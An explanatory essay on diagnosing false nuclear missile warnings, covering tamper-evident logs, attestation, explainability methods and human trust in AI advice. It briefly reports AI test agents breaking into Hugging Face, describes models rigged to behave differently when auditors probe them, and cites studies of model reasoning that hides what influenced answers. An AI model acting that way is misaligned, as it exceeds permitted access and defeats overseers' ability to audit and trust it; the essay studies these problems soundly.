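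Engineers could narrow down the cause by comparing channels. According to the Department of Defense report that Brown sent to Carter on 7 June, each channel of NORAD's system had its own minicomputer for this job, and the faulty one served channel B, which was in use at the time. If the log showed that channel A had received the same 000, run the same program and produced 000, a programming error would be unlikely unless it depended on exact timing, since the same program should give the same output for the same input. If the program in channel B's memory also matched the approved copy, a hardware fault would be the most likely explanation, although an intruder could have altered the program and restored the approved copy before anyone looked.

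A record of a hundred bad messages would reveal more than a record of one. It would show, for instance, whether the multiplexer had really sent the puzzling figures of 9,000 on 28 May and 6 on 6 June.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

An intruder who can change missile data may be able to change the log too. A tamper-evident log makes later changes detectable by linking its entries in a hash chain. A hash is a short code calculated from the contents of an entry, and in a chain each hash also depends on the one before it.

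Here is a toy version with three entries. To get each new code, multiply the previous code by 7, add the missile count and keep the last two digits. The starting code is 11.

| Entry | Missile count | Calculation | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 × 11 + 0 = 77 | 77 |
| 2 | 2 | 7 × 77 + 2 = 541 | 41 |
| 3 | 0 | 7 × 41 + 0 = 287 | 87 |

Suppose an intruder changes the count in entry 2 to 0 to hide the false missiles. The code for that entry should now be 39, because 7 × 77 = 539, but the log still has 41. Correcting a code makes the next one in the chain wrong. If the intruder changes the 41 to 39, the third code should be 73, because 7 × 39 = 273, but the log still has 87.

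But the intruder can recalculate all the codes, which takes a computer a moment. The rewritten chain of 77, 39 and 73 is consistent, so the change can be detected only by comparing it with an 87 that somebody stored earlier on another machine. Different people therefore have to control the outside copy. If the log sends out its latest code every second, an intruder has about a second to rewrite a new entry without leaving a mismatch. The outside code also makes it possible to detect that someone has cut off the end of the log, which leaves a shorter but consistent chain.

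The outside code shows that something has changed, but restoring the original requires a full copy of the entries on the other machine.

The toy rule is too weak for real use. An intruder could change entry 2 to 0 and entry 3 to 14, and the last code would still be 87, since 273 + 14 = 287. Real logs use functions such as SHA-256, which produces codes of 256 binary digits. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different records with the same SHA-256 code.

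A hash chain protects a record only after it enters the log. If a spoofed signal reports two missiles, the log will preserve the false count just as it would a true one. The simulated attack of November 1979 would have produced a valid chain. A sensor could sign its readings with a secret key, so that investigators could later confirm which sensor they came from and that nobody had altered them on the way. But the signature would be valid even if the reading came from sunlight on a cloud rather than a missile.

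### Proving which software was running

The log may contain an entry that version 12 of a program was running. A compromised computer could write that entry while running something else. Remote attestation is a method by which a machine proves to another machine what software it runs. It usually relies on a small security chip that is separate from the main processor, and works roughly as follows:

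1. As the machine starts, each program calculates the hash of the next program before handing over to it. The chip adds each hash to a chain like the one above.
2. A checking computer sends the machine a new random number.
3. The chip signs the random number and the latest code in its chain, using a secret key that never leaves the chip.
4. The checking computer verifies the signature and compares the code with the one that the approved software would produce.

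The random number stops an intruder from replaying an earlier correct answer. An altered program produces a different code, which it cannot remove because the chip only allows additions to the chain until the next restart. For a learned system, the hashes should cover the model's weights as well as its program, so that investigators know which version to rerun.

Attestation usually describes what a machine loaded when it started. An intruder who later exploits a flaw to take over an approved program may leave the codes unchanged. The approved program may also contain errors. The check also depends on the security chip and its manufacturer being trustworthy.

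If the chip really was to blame in June 1980, the multiplexer would probably have passed such a check, because it would have been running the right program. A pass would still have been useful evidence, making an altered program less likely and giving engineers more reason to look at the hardware.

### What the tapes from USS Vincennes settled

Recordings helped resolve a dispute of this kind in 1988. On 3 July the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Captain Will Rogers said information from Aegis, the ship's radar and weapons system, had led him to believe the airliner was an Iranian fighter. It was reasonable to suspect a malfunction, because the ship's main radar had broken down a month earlier (Los Angeles Times, *Aegis Malfunctioned a Month Before Iran Air Disaster*). The ship had 21 recording tracks, and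 the Navy sent tapes from some of them to a laboratory in Virginia.

The crew had reported an aircraft descending towards the ship at about 450 knots. The ship's computer records showed the airliner climbing and flying far more slowly, according to leaked findings in the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. The Pentagon's investigators also concluded that the crew had misinterpreted the data on the airliner's altitude, speed and bearing, according to the newspaper's *Pentagon Clears Vincennes' Crew*.

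The tapes were weaker evidence because they came from the system under suspicion, and a faulty radar would have recorded its own faulty readings. But the frigate USS Sides had tracked the same aircraft, and according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655 [IR655]*, its data agreed with the flight path on the tapes. That agreement is the best reason to believe that Aegis had measured the flight correctly.

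The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives an explanation for the crew's error that involves the computer after all. Rogers asked for an update on the contact using its computer-generated number, 4474. By then the Aegis computer had matched the airliner to a track from Sides, numbered 4131, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet. Rogers was told that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the Navy jet.

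If this account is right, the radar worked and the sailor who answered may have read the screen correctly. The error arose because the computer reused a track number that people were still using in conversation. Investigators cannot learn this from a recording of the airliner's path. They need to know which number Rogers asked about, when the computer reassigned it and which track the sailor had called up. The Iran Chamber Society therefore claims too much when it credits the tapes with verifying "the timing and nature of all actions". A warning log should give each object a permanent number, or at least record every change of number.

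The commander of Sides judged that the aircraft was a civilian airliner, but he assumed that Vincennes had a better radar picture and did not pass on his assessment.

The tapes could not have helped Rogers, who fired seven minutes after the airliner took off. The Pentagon published its findings in August.

Attribution can take days even when the records are digital. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI platform Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them.

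### Cost, secrecy and time

Data volume is a weaker objection than it may seem, at least for messages. The GAO counted 84 computers in NORAD's system in 1981. Suppose each handled ten messages a second, and the log kept a 200-byte copy of each message at entry and exit. The log would grow by 84 × 2 × 10 × 200, or 336,000 bytes a second. A year's copies would total about 11 terabytes, which fits on one modern hard drive.

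Raw sensor data would need much more space. An infrared satellite with a million detector elements, each producing a two-byte reading ten times a second, would generate 20 million bytes a second, or about 630 terabytes a year. One compromise would be to keep everything for 30 days, which takes 52 terabytes, and to save the two hours around each possible threat permanently. At NORAD's old rate of 98 possible threats a year, this would add about 14 terabytes a year to the permanent record. A satellite that filters its data on board might not be able to send all the raw readings to the ground, so the log would have to record the filter's settings instead.

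This compromise works badly against an enemy who hides a launch or replays quiet data, because no alarm would mark which hours to save. Engineers could also save some hours at random and the hours around every known test launch, but if an intruder went unnoticed for more than 30 days, most of the raw data from the start of the intrusion would be gone. The Vela satellite that detected a flash in 1979 had a similar limitation. It started recording only when the flash triggered it, so nobody can check the background light just before.

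An enemy could also learn from a detailed log how bright a plume must be to set off a warning and when each sensor was out of service. That is a good reason to keep the log secret, but its hashes need not be. Nobody can practically work out a long record from its hash. Short records would need random digits added before hashing, or anyone could hash guesses such as "000" and look for a match. The Air Force could deposit a hash every hour with the GAO, or even with a foreign government. If it later released a record, outsiders could confirm that nobody had altered it since the deposit. But they could not tell from the deposit whether the Air Force had withheld other records that contradicted it.

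A recorder can also create new faults, as NORAD's line check did in 1980. It should therefore only be able to receive data. For example, it could sit at the end of an optical fibre with no transmitter on its side, so that neither a fault nor an intruder in the recorder could send anything back into the warning system.

The most serious objection to a log is that it rarely helps within minutes, because nobody has time to read thousands of messages while a president waits. But a program can compare entry and exit copies immediately, and NORAD added one that did this after the June alarms. If it had been working on 3 June, it could have flagged the change from 000 to 002 before SAC sent its crews to their aircraft. SAC would still have needed sensor data to determine whether missiles were coming. Such a program also needs testing, as the failure of NORAD's software trap on 6 June showed.

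### What existing rules require

The rules that come closest to requiring such a log cover other systems or other kinds of record. The 2023 version of the US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, on autonomous weapons, calls for AI with auditable methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation. These requirements mostly concern how engineers built a system. They would help investigators find out which data had trained a classifier, but the directive does not specify which messages, screens or model versions to save during a particular incident. It also applies to weapon systems, so it probably does not cover a warning network, which does not fire weapons.

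The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. But it exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not cover missile warning.

A rule for warning systems would also have to specify who keeps the log. Hart and Goldwater found that in 1980 SAC managed the sensors, the Air Force's communications command managed the communications equipment, and a third command ran the post inside Cheyenne Mountain. If each had kept its own log with its own clock and message numbers, engineers would have struggled to follow one message from a satellite to a screen at SAC. If they had used a shared clock and shared message numbers, the division could have helped, because each command could have held a copy of the others' records.

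## What would an explanation have to show, and can current methods show it?

A log can show what a classifier received and what it reported, but not why one led to the other. Researchers have developed several methods for explaining a learned system's output, and it is tempting to hope that they would reveal the cause of a false warning. But someone who asks why a classifier reported a missile could be asking three different things:

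- Which inputs moved the model's output?
- Were those inputs trustworthy?
- What in the world produced them?

Suppose an explanation shows that a classifier reported a missile because of a bright spot moving across one corner of a satellite picture. An officer would learn which inputs mattered, but the explanation would be the same if sunlit clouds, a failing detector or an intruder had put the spot there. Sunlit clouds would be a harmless event recorded accurately, whereas a failing detector or an intruder would make the readings themselves wrong.

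Most explanation methods show only which inputs mattered, because they examine only the model and its input. Knowing that a reading is sound does not reveal what caused it either. The Soviet computer's "highest" reliability rating in 1983 did not help Petrov identify the source of the light.

### What an officer and an investigator need

A duty officer with a few minutes to spare needs four pieces of information. For a false warning caused by a sunlit cloud, they might look like this:

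| What the officer needs to know | Example |
|---|---|
| Which sensors contribute to the warning? | Only the satellite |
| Which sensors disagree? | The radar, which is working and should have found a missile a minute ago |
| How unfamiliar is the input? | Fewer than one scene in 1,000 is this far from the training data |
| What would change the verdict? | The warning would end if the bright patch were 36% dimmer |

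A test signal from the radar and separate scores for each sensor would answer the questions about sensors without any explanation method. Nothing in the table identifies the cloud, but together the answers give good reason to doubt the warning, unless an enemy has deceived the radar.

An investigator has weeks and can rerun the recorded data, so the explanation can be much more detailed. It should identify the detector elements and frames that mattered, the model version that was running, and the training examples that led it to respond this way. These details mainly show engineers where to look for the outside evidence they need to establish the cause.

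### Five ways to explain one warning

We can use the invented classifier from earlier to show how the main methods work. Its score is 5 × brightness + 4 × motion − 5. The sunlit cloud has a brightness of 2 and no motion, so it scores 5, which gives a confidence of 99.3%.

**Feature attribution** divides the score among the inputs. The result depends on the baseline, which is the scene that the method compares with the cloud:

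| Baseline | Due to brightness | Due to motion | Total difference in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark, motionless scene (score −5) | +10 | 0 | +10 |
| Typical missile (score 4) | +5 | −4 | +1 |

Both rows are correct. With the dark scene as the baseline, the officer learns that brightness caused the whole warning. With the missile as the baseline, the officer also learns that the object does not move like a missile, which is the more useful clue.

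Large models do not simply add up their inputs, so attribution methods have to approximate. SHAP, a widely used method, measures how much the output changes when an input is added to those already included, and averages this over every possible order of adding the inputs. LIME, also common, makes many small changes to the input and fits a simple formula to the resulting outputs.

**Counterfactual explanations** describe a change that would reverse the verdict. The classifier alerts officers when its confidence exceeds 80%, a score of about 1.39. The cloud would fall below that level if its brightness dropped by more than 36%, from 2 to below 1.28. It has no motion to reduce. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) presents a drone security tool that considers only changes within the range of real data and notifies the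 operator if it finds none that would reverse the verdict.

**Comparison with training examples** finds the training scenes most similar to the new one. If we plot scenes by brightness and motion, the cloud is 1.4 units from a typical missile and 1 unit from a motionless gas flare. If nearly all ordinary scenes had a training example within 0.2 units, the cloud would stand out as unfamiliar. However, this method is easy to deceive, because an intruder could replay a real launch from the training data and produce a perfect match.

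**Inspection of internal representations** means examining the long lists of numbers that a neural network computes from its input. One number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite each list as a sum of a few "features", each ideally corresponding to something recognisable, such as glare or a moving plume. Engineers could then check whether the glare feature was active when the classifier reported a missile.

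Only language models can produce **written reasoning**, a paragraph explaining how they reached a conclusion. An officer can read it without training, but the same model generates it, and it may not describe the computation that produced the answer.

### Do explanations match the model?

An explanation is faithful if it accurately describes what the model did with a particular input. Researchers usually test this by removing inputs and observing how the output changes. If an attribution method ranks brightness as the most important input, removing brightness should change the output most.

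Two common tests of this kind can give opposite results. Sufficiency measures how well the model's verdict holds up when it receives only the inputs that the explanation names. Comprehensiveness measures how far the verdict falls when those inputs are missing. Suppose a fusion model reports a missile at 98%, using two satellites, A and B, and a radar:

| Explanation | Confidence with only this sensor | Confidence without this sensor |
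|---|---|---|
| "Satellite A caused the warning" | 90% | 97% |
| "The radar caused the warning" | 30% | 92% |

Satellite A scores higher on sufficiency because its data alone nearly produce the full warning. The radar scores higher on comprehensiveness because satellite B can stand in for satellite A, but nothing can replace the radar. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that these two tests and a third can disagree about which of two explanations ranks higher. They argue that the right test depends on what the explanation is for. An officer would want both columns, since one shows what could have caused the warning by itself and the other shows how much the warning would weaken without each sensor.

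Removing an input is difficult. Engineers who blank out part of a picture have to fill the hole with a substitute, such as black, noise or an average scene. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that this choice can change which attribution method ranks best. A blanked-out picture may also be unlike anything in the training data, so the model's response may reveal little about how it handles real scenes. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore counts an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of a change and the model's training covered changes of that kind.

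Some tests are also too easy to pass. One test checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the output, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that some methods guarantee this by design, so passing the test proves nothing about them. For example, both rows of the cloud's attribution table add up correctly, yet they give different impressions of the warning.

The best recent results for sensor-like data are fairly good. *GRAIL* (2026) presents a method for explaining classifiers of signals that change over time, such as heart recordings. The method ranks parts of a signal by importance. Depending on the dataset, its rankings had a correlation of 0.66 to 0.92 with the effect of removing those parts, where 1 would be a perfect match. It beat twelve other methods on every dataset, but some of this lead may come from the test, which removed parts of the signal in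 the same way as the method's own calculation.

Results for internal representations are much weaker. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created artificial network data from 3,200 known features and tested whether four kinds of autoencoder could recover them. In the more realistic of two set-ups, all four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mostly found the features that occurred most often. This would be a serious weakness in missile warning, where launches and freak reflections are rare.

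The team then used real language models and fixed parts of the autoencoders at random values. The features of these partly random autoencoders scored 0.87 for understandability, against 0.90 for those of fully trained ones. A feature that looks like "moving plume" to an engineer is therefore weak evidence that the network uses that concept.

Combining two methods does not necessarily help. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP* (2026) applied SHAP to 116 internal features of this kind, then altered the features directly to measure their effects. SHAP's estimates of how much each feature mattered correlated at only 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects. In the simpler of the two models tested, its estimates of whether a feature pushed the output up or down were no better than chance.

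Explanation methods often contradict one another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six methods on four datasets and found frequent disagreement, and 84% of the practitioners interviewed had encountered it in their own work. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) found that no attribution method was best under all conditions, and warned that choosing one by reputation could produce plausible but inaccurate explanations.

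### Explanations that someone has rigged

A dishonest supplier can also build a model that produces false explanations. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on the two best-known attribution methods. The attack works because both methods test a model with artificially altered inputs, which often look different from real data. According to *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021), an attacker can train a detector to recognise these inputs. The model then gives harmless-looking outputs during the test and the outputs the attacker wants on real data.

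A supplier could use this trick to hide a fusion model's failure to use the radar. The model's output would depend on the radar data when an auditor probed it, but not in service. Auditors would have a better chance of detecting this if they tested the model on real recordings in which the satellite and the radar disagreed, because the model could not distinguish those from live data.

Even without tampering with the model, the supplier could try several methods, baselines and tests, which give different results, and submit the most flattering one. Engineers can guard against this by committing to a method and baseline before anyone sees the results.

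### How far to trust written reasoning

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested whether language models mention what influenced their answers. He added hints to 498 multiple-choice questions and gave the questions to 12 models that write out their reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Earlier tests found rates of 25% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1.

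Acknowledgement also varied with the kind of hint. The 12 models acknowledged only 53.9% of the "sycophancy" hints, which appeal to the tendency to agree with an answer someone else suggests. In a warning centre, a message that a senior commander expected an attack might similarly influence a model's summary, and the model's written reasoning might not mention it.

These percentages are imprecise, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 answers gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to the approach itself, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. That may be right about faithfulness, but if a summary and its reasoning both omit planted text that changed the conclusion, an investigator still has to find that text by other means.

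Newer models can be harder to check. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

A faithful explanation could still mislead an officer who reads too much into it. Researchers rarely check for this, according to *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025). None of the experiments below tested missile-warning officers.

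The closest to a military warning task is by Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, who compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 civilians of similar age and education. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile. They then received advice from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the results were:

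| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% of trials | 9.0% of trials |
| Rejected correct advice | 44.4% of trials | 45.1% of trials |

The cadets showed less automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's wrong advice too readily, than the civilians did, but both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested than when it was described as untested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training may explain the cadets' better results. That is plausible, but the civilians took the test three years earlier, and the cadets were much more accurate in the practice rounds.

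This experiment did not include explanations, but Nguyen and colleagues tested them by asking 57 people with some experience of AI to review 20 alerts about cyberattacks on drones. The AI was right about 14 and wrong about 6. One group saw only the AI's verdicts, another also had a dashboard with attributions, counterfactuals and other tools, and a third could question a chatbot about the same material.

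| | Verdict only | Dashboard | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |
| Agreement with the AI | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Kept a correct first answer when the AI was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |

Explanations made people more accurate overall but much worse at resisting the AI's mistakes. The likely cause of both is that people agreed with the AI more often, and it was usually right. Someone who accepted all of the AI's verdicts would have scored 70%, about the same as the chatbot group.

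In a missile-warning system, that benefit could become a harm. NORAD's warnings of attack in 1979 and 1980 were all false, so explanations that made officers more inclined to agree with them would have made the officers' decisions worse.

The participants also reviewed the drone alerts after the event, so they were under less pressure than a duty officer. It is unclear how time pressure would change the results. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias among pathologists, cites conflicting research on whether people rely more or less on automation when they are short of time. Explanations also take time to read. In *Less or More* (2025), which tested them on very small screens, every kind of explanation delayed people's choices, and unstructured ones did so the most.

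The wider evidence is mixed, but it does not suggest that explanations reliably help people catch errors. Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* that an AI's predictions tended to improve people's decisions, but they found no conclusive evidence that explanations added anything. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), neutrally worded explanations made people follow the AI more often, but no style of explanation significantly changed their accuracy.

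An explanation's format may suit some people and mislead others. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined cases in which the AI wrongly disagreed with a person's first answer. With a written explanation, people without AI experience switched to the wrong answer 73.3% of the time, compared with 36.9% for people with experience. But bar charts misled the experienced group 59.0% of the time.

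However, research reviewed in *AI Knows Best?* (2025) found that causal explanations helped people recognise when an AI was wrong, and that people were more likely to question it when its visual and written explanations conflicted.

### Would simpler models be better?

Engineers could avoid some of these problems by using a model that people can inspect directly. For example, a simple rule might report a missile only if brightness and motion are both at least 0.5. Here it is beside the learned formula, which stands in for a network too large to inspect:

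| Scene | Brightness | Motion | Learned formula | Simple rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit cloud | 2 | 0 | 99.3%, alert | No alert |
| Dim missile | 0.6 | 1 | 88%, alert | Alert |
| Bright missile flying almost straight at the satellite | 1.5 | 0.1 | 95%, alert | No alert |
| Several clouds reflecting the sun in turn | 1 | 1 | 98.2%, alert | Alert |

The rule rejects the single cloud because nothing moved, and an officer can see that at once. But it misses a real missile that barely moves in the picture, and both systems misclassify the series of clouds. An inspectable model makes it easy to see which inputs mattered, but it is no better than a complicated one at showing whether those inputs were trustworthy or what produced them.

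Using a model that people can follow may reduce accuracy only modestly. Nguyen and colleagues compared six models for classifying cyberattacks on drones. The best, which combines many decision trees, was right 81.1% of the time. A single decision tree, which a person can follow step by step if it is small enough, was right 77.5% of the time, or about one extra mistake in every 28 cases. It beat the other four models, including a neural network. In missile warning, though, which cases the simpler model got wrong would matter more than its average accuracy, because one missed attack could outweigh the benefit of explaining a great many false alarms.

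Designers could keep the complicated model and also show each sensor's result beside the fused score, without reducing the computer's accuracy. This kind of comparison helped officers reject the false data in 1980.

However, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) suggests that separate displays can backfire. In its experiment, 240 people judged whether used cars were overpriced, with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. All saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw its separate verdicts from the photographs and from the technical details.

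| | Overall verdict only | Separate verdicts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected wrong advice when the two verdicts agreed | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Rejected wrong advice when they disagreed | 46.2% | 46.7% |

People caught fewer mistakes when they could see that the two verdicts agreed, and they made no use of disagreements they could see. The AI was equally accurate whether the verdicts agreed or not, so agreement should not have reassured anyone. Both verdicts also came from the same AI model and could share its errors, much as the satellite and radar lines on a NORAD display could both be wrong because of one faulty computer.

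Half the participants also received written explanations, which made them follow correct advice more often but did not measurably help them reject wrong advice. Even the group that received both separate verdicts and explanations made the right decision only 66.9% of the time, less often than if they had always followed the AI.

The result does not transfer directly to missile warning. The experiment deliberately made agreement meaningless, whereas agreement between a satellite and a radar is strong evidence against a simple sensor fault. Also, nobody told the car buyers what a disagreement meant or whether their answers were right, but officers could practise with feedback.

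Mishra and colleagues suggest showing the separate verdicts only when they conflict. Warning officers would soon learn that a missing panel means the verdicts agree, so the false reassurance might return. Their other suggestion, to state what the disagreement means for the system's reliability, seems more promising. A message such as "The radar should have found this missile a minute ago and has not" is more useful than two percentages. If the satellite and radar data have passed through the same computer, the display should show that too.

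Raw data may also encourage healthy doubt about the AI. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who made more use of the underlying evidence felt less reliant on the AI, while those who made more use of its explanations felt more reliant. This was only a correlation, so sceptical people may simply have been more likely to check the evidence.

A separate display is useful only if officers have time to consult it and permission to act on it. SAC's duty controller lacked that permission on 3 June 1980.

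## What can be done when the cause cannot be established in time?

Officers who cannot find the cause of a warning can still begin with steps they can undo. On 3 June 1980, Strategic Air Command's duty controller ordered bomber crews to start their engines in response to a false warning of missiles. The crews were back in their barracks about half an hour later, but nobody could have recalled missiles launched on the same evidence.

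### How sure is sure enough?

Starting engines, moving command aircraft and telephoning advisers are reversible steps, but launching a missile is not. Comparing expected losses shows how much confidence each step needs.

Let p be the chance that the attack is real, F the loss from acting when there is no attack, and M the extra loss from failing to act when there is one. Acting is the better choice if

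p × M > (1 − p) × F

so p has to be greater than F / (F + M). The losses below are invented, with a million units standing for a nuclear war that starts by mistake.

| Step | F | M | Chance of attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start bomber engines | 1 | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Start engines, with a 1 in 100,000 chance that the other side misreads this and war follows | 11 | 1,000 | 1.1% |
| Start engines, with a 1 in 1,000 chance of the same | 1,001 | 1,000 | 50% |
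| Launch land-based missiles when other forces would survive an attack | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99% |
| Launch them when nothing else would survive | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 50% |

For a launch, M is smaller than it may seem. Firing back does not stop warheads already in flight, so M covers only what a country loses by responding later, mainly the missiles destroyed in their silos.

In the earlier crisis example, the chance of attack was 3.4% after a first warning and 64% after a second sensor confirmed it. On these figures, the first warning would justify starting engines, but even the confirmed warning would not justify a launch as long as other forces could survive. If nothing else would survive, a 64% chance would be enough to justify a launch, although more than a third of such warnings would be false.

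The second and third rows show why officers cannot treat reversible steps as without risk. The other side will probably ignore a few running engines in calm times, but it may not in a crisis. If the risk of a misreading rises to 1 in 1,000, a first warning no longer justifies an order that looked like an easy choice when the risk was lower.

The other side's reaction to precautions taken during a false alarm can also be mistaken for evidence of an attack. If Soviet officers had noticed the American bombers and raised their own readiness, American intelligence would have reported the change, which could have raised NORAD's confidence in an attack. Officers can reduce this risk by starting with steps that are hard to see from outside, such as telephoning the sensor sites, but those steps do not protect the bombers.

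### The dispute over the human safeguards

In June 1980 Defense Secretary Harold Brown assured President Carter that "human safeguards" left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken", according to the National Security Archive. He also warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert. But after the May and June alarms he also told Carter, "I Consider the Situation To Be Very Serious", as quoted in a headline in the Archive's later update.

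Hart and Goldwater agreed with Brown's reassurance. They wrote that "in no way" had the United States been close to unleashing nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people corrected the machines. They called the engine starts prudent because bombers have only a few minutes to escape an attack, and pointed out that senior leaders control the many further steps required before a nuclear mission.

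Scott Sagan saw organisational failure in the same events. As the National Security Archive summarises his argument, the false warnings were symptoms of deeper problems in the design of the command system, and officials preferred to blame a 46-cent chip or a wrongly loaded tape. Sagan thought that at a time of serious tension, officers might have been more nervous and sent bombers into the air, or worse. Blair was more worried about war plans. He thought safeguards such as confirming that an attack was under way weakened once launch under attack entered those plans in the late 1970s.

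In *Reviewing a 1980 SASC Report*, Huessy, a defence consultant who supports keeping land-based missiles, writes that claims of a near miss "appear to be greatly exaggerated". He argues that nobody has ever convened a missile attack conference, and that nobody he has met in nearly 40 years of nuclear seminars knows of a conference that asked a president to consider using a nuclear weapon. This testimony is useful, though informal. But he also writes that no "threat conference" has ever been convened, while the report he is reviewing lists four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980.

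Huessy says that the United States does not rely on launching under attack and would consider it only during a massive strike on the country and its land-based missiles. Those who want to keep the option usually argue that it helps to prevent such a strike, because an enemy who cannot count on destroying the missiles in their silos has less to gain by attacking. That benefit exists even if no president ever uses the option. But the option is credible only if a president could use it within the few minutes when the cause of a warning may still be unknown.

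The two sides agree on most of the facts. Brown and the senators were describing what happened, and nothing published shows that anyone came close to ordering a launch. Sagan and Blair were asking what might happen next time, and a short run of harmless outcomes is too little evidence to settle that. Marsh counted six threat assessment conferences in six years. If each had carried a 39% chance of ending in a launch, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of all six ending without one. Nobody believes the chance was that high, but the record alone cannot rule it out.

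Tension also affects how people respond to a warning. Wright credits low tension between the two countries with making people sceptical of the November 1979 warning from the start. The best evidence would therefore come from false alarms during crises. According to the National Security Archive, several occurred during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, some involving NORAD. They did not lead to war, which supports Brown, but they also stayed almost unknown for many years, which fits Sagan's complaint that organisations are reluctant to learn from mistakes.

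Soviet records could also help by showing whether duty officers noticed the American alerts of 1979 and 1980 and how they responded. The fear of a chain reaction would look weaker if they noticed and did nothing, but Sagan's case would be much stronger if they raised their own readiness. Realistic exercises could test the human safeguards directly, provided that the officers did not know in advance when false data would appear and no real forces could respond to it.

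### Waiting for a detonation

The surest protection against a false warning is to wait until a nuclear weapon has exploded before launching, because a faulty chip or a sunlit cloud cannot cause a nuclear explosion.

But the people who would give the order might die in the first explosions. Hart and Goldwater noted that after an attack by submarine missiles, the United States would depend mainly on command posts that had taken off in time. Other ways to keep the ability to respond carry their own dangers. Fearing a strike on its leaders, the Soviet Union built Perimeter, which the National Security Archive describes as a semi-automatic launch system. Under certain conditions, such as nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with political and military leaders, a few people in a deep bunker could launch command rockets that would transmit launch orders to missiles in silos.

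A system like Perimeter lets a government wait, but the diagnosis then depends on the system's few operators and on the sensors that report explosions. Data from such sensors can be hard to interpret, as the dispute over the flash of September 1979 shows. A single real explosion would also leave doubts, since it could be an accident or the work of a third party.

### Separating those who assess from those who respond

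Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country is under attack separate from the job of responding. The people they asked agreed, because both jobs would come at a time of "incredible tension" and involve different considerations. But the senators admitted that the question had received little or no formal study, and asked for more work to find out whether "the intuitive conclusion is the correct one".

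The June 1980 incident only partly supports the idea, because SAC sent its crews to their aircraft even though NORAD saw no missiles. Separation helps only if the assessment controls the response. One corrective measure addressed this by requiring NORAD's commander to determine that the United States was under attack before anyone went beyond basic precautions, according to a Pentagon fact sheet published by the National Security Archive.

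Separating threat assessment from response also takes time, and doubts can get lost when one group passes its conclusion to another. A responder who hears only "high confidence" may not learn that one sensor disagreed. In Blair's more recent sequence, the head of Strategic Command briefs the president on both the threat and the options for responding. This is faster, but it doesn't separate the two roles as cleanly as the senators wanted.

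### Relying on forces that can survive

In the table, the confidence needed for a launch fell from 99% to 50% when nothing else could survive an attack. A country with submarines at sea can wait for better evidence. Huessy writes that American forces are "postured so we can always wait", and that the certainty of a response matters far more than its speed.

If that is right, it weakens the case for launching under attack, since a force that can always wait does not need to fire within minutes. This argument also depends on orders reaching the submarines after an attack on the command system.

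A bigger problem is that one country's submarines do not make its opponent more willing to wait. They may make it less willing, because a submarine close to shore can strike with only a few minutes' warning. Even if the United States is willing to wait, Russia or China could still launch at it in response to a false alarm. Both sides therefore need survivable forces, and each government has to trust its own.

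### A default rule for suspected interference

Officers could also agree beforehand what to do when they suspect jamming or spoofing. Under one possible rule, they would count data from the affected source neither for nor against an attack. They would take only reversible steps, and nobody would launch until sources outside the suspected interference had confirmed an attack.

Ignoring the affected source is almost the opposite of a rule NORAD once considered, which would have counted an unexplained outage in a crisis as a sign of attack. Ignoring the source also removes the benefit of spoofing an attack through one sensor.

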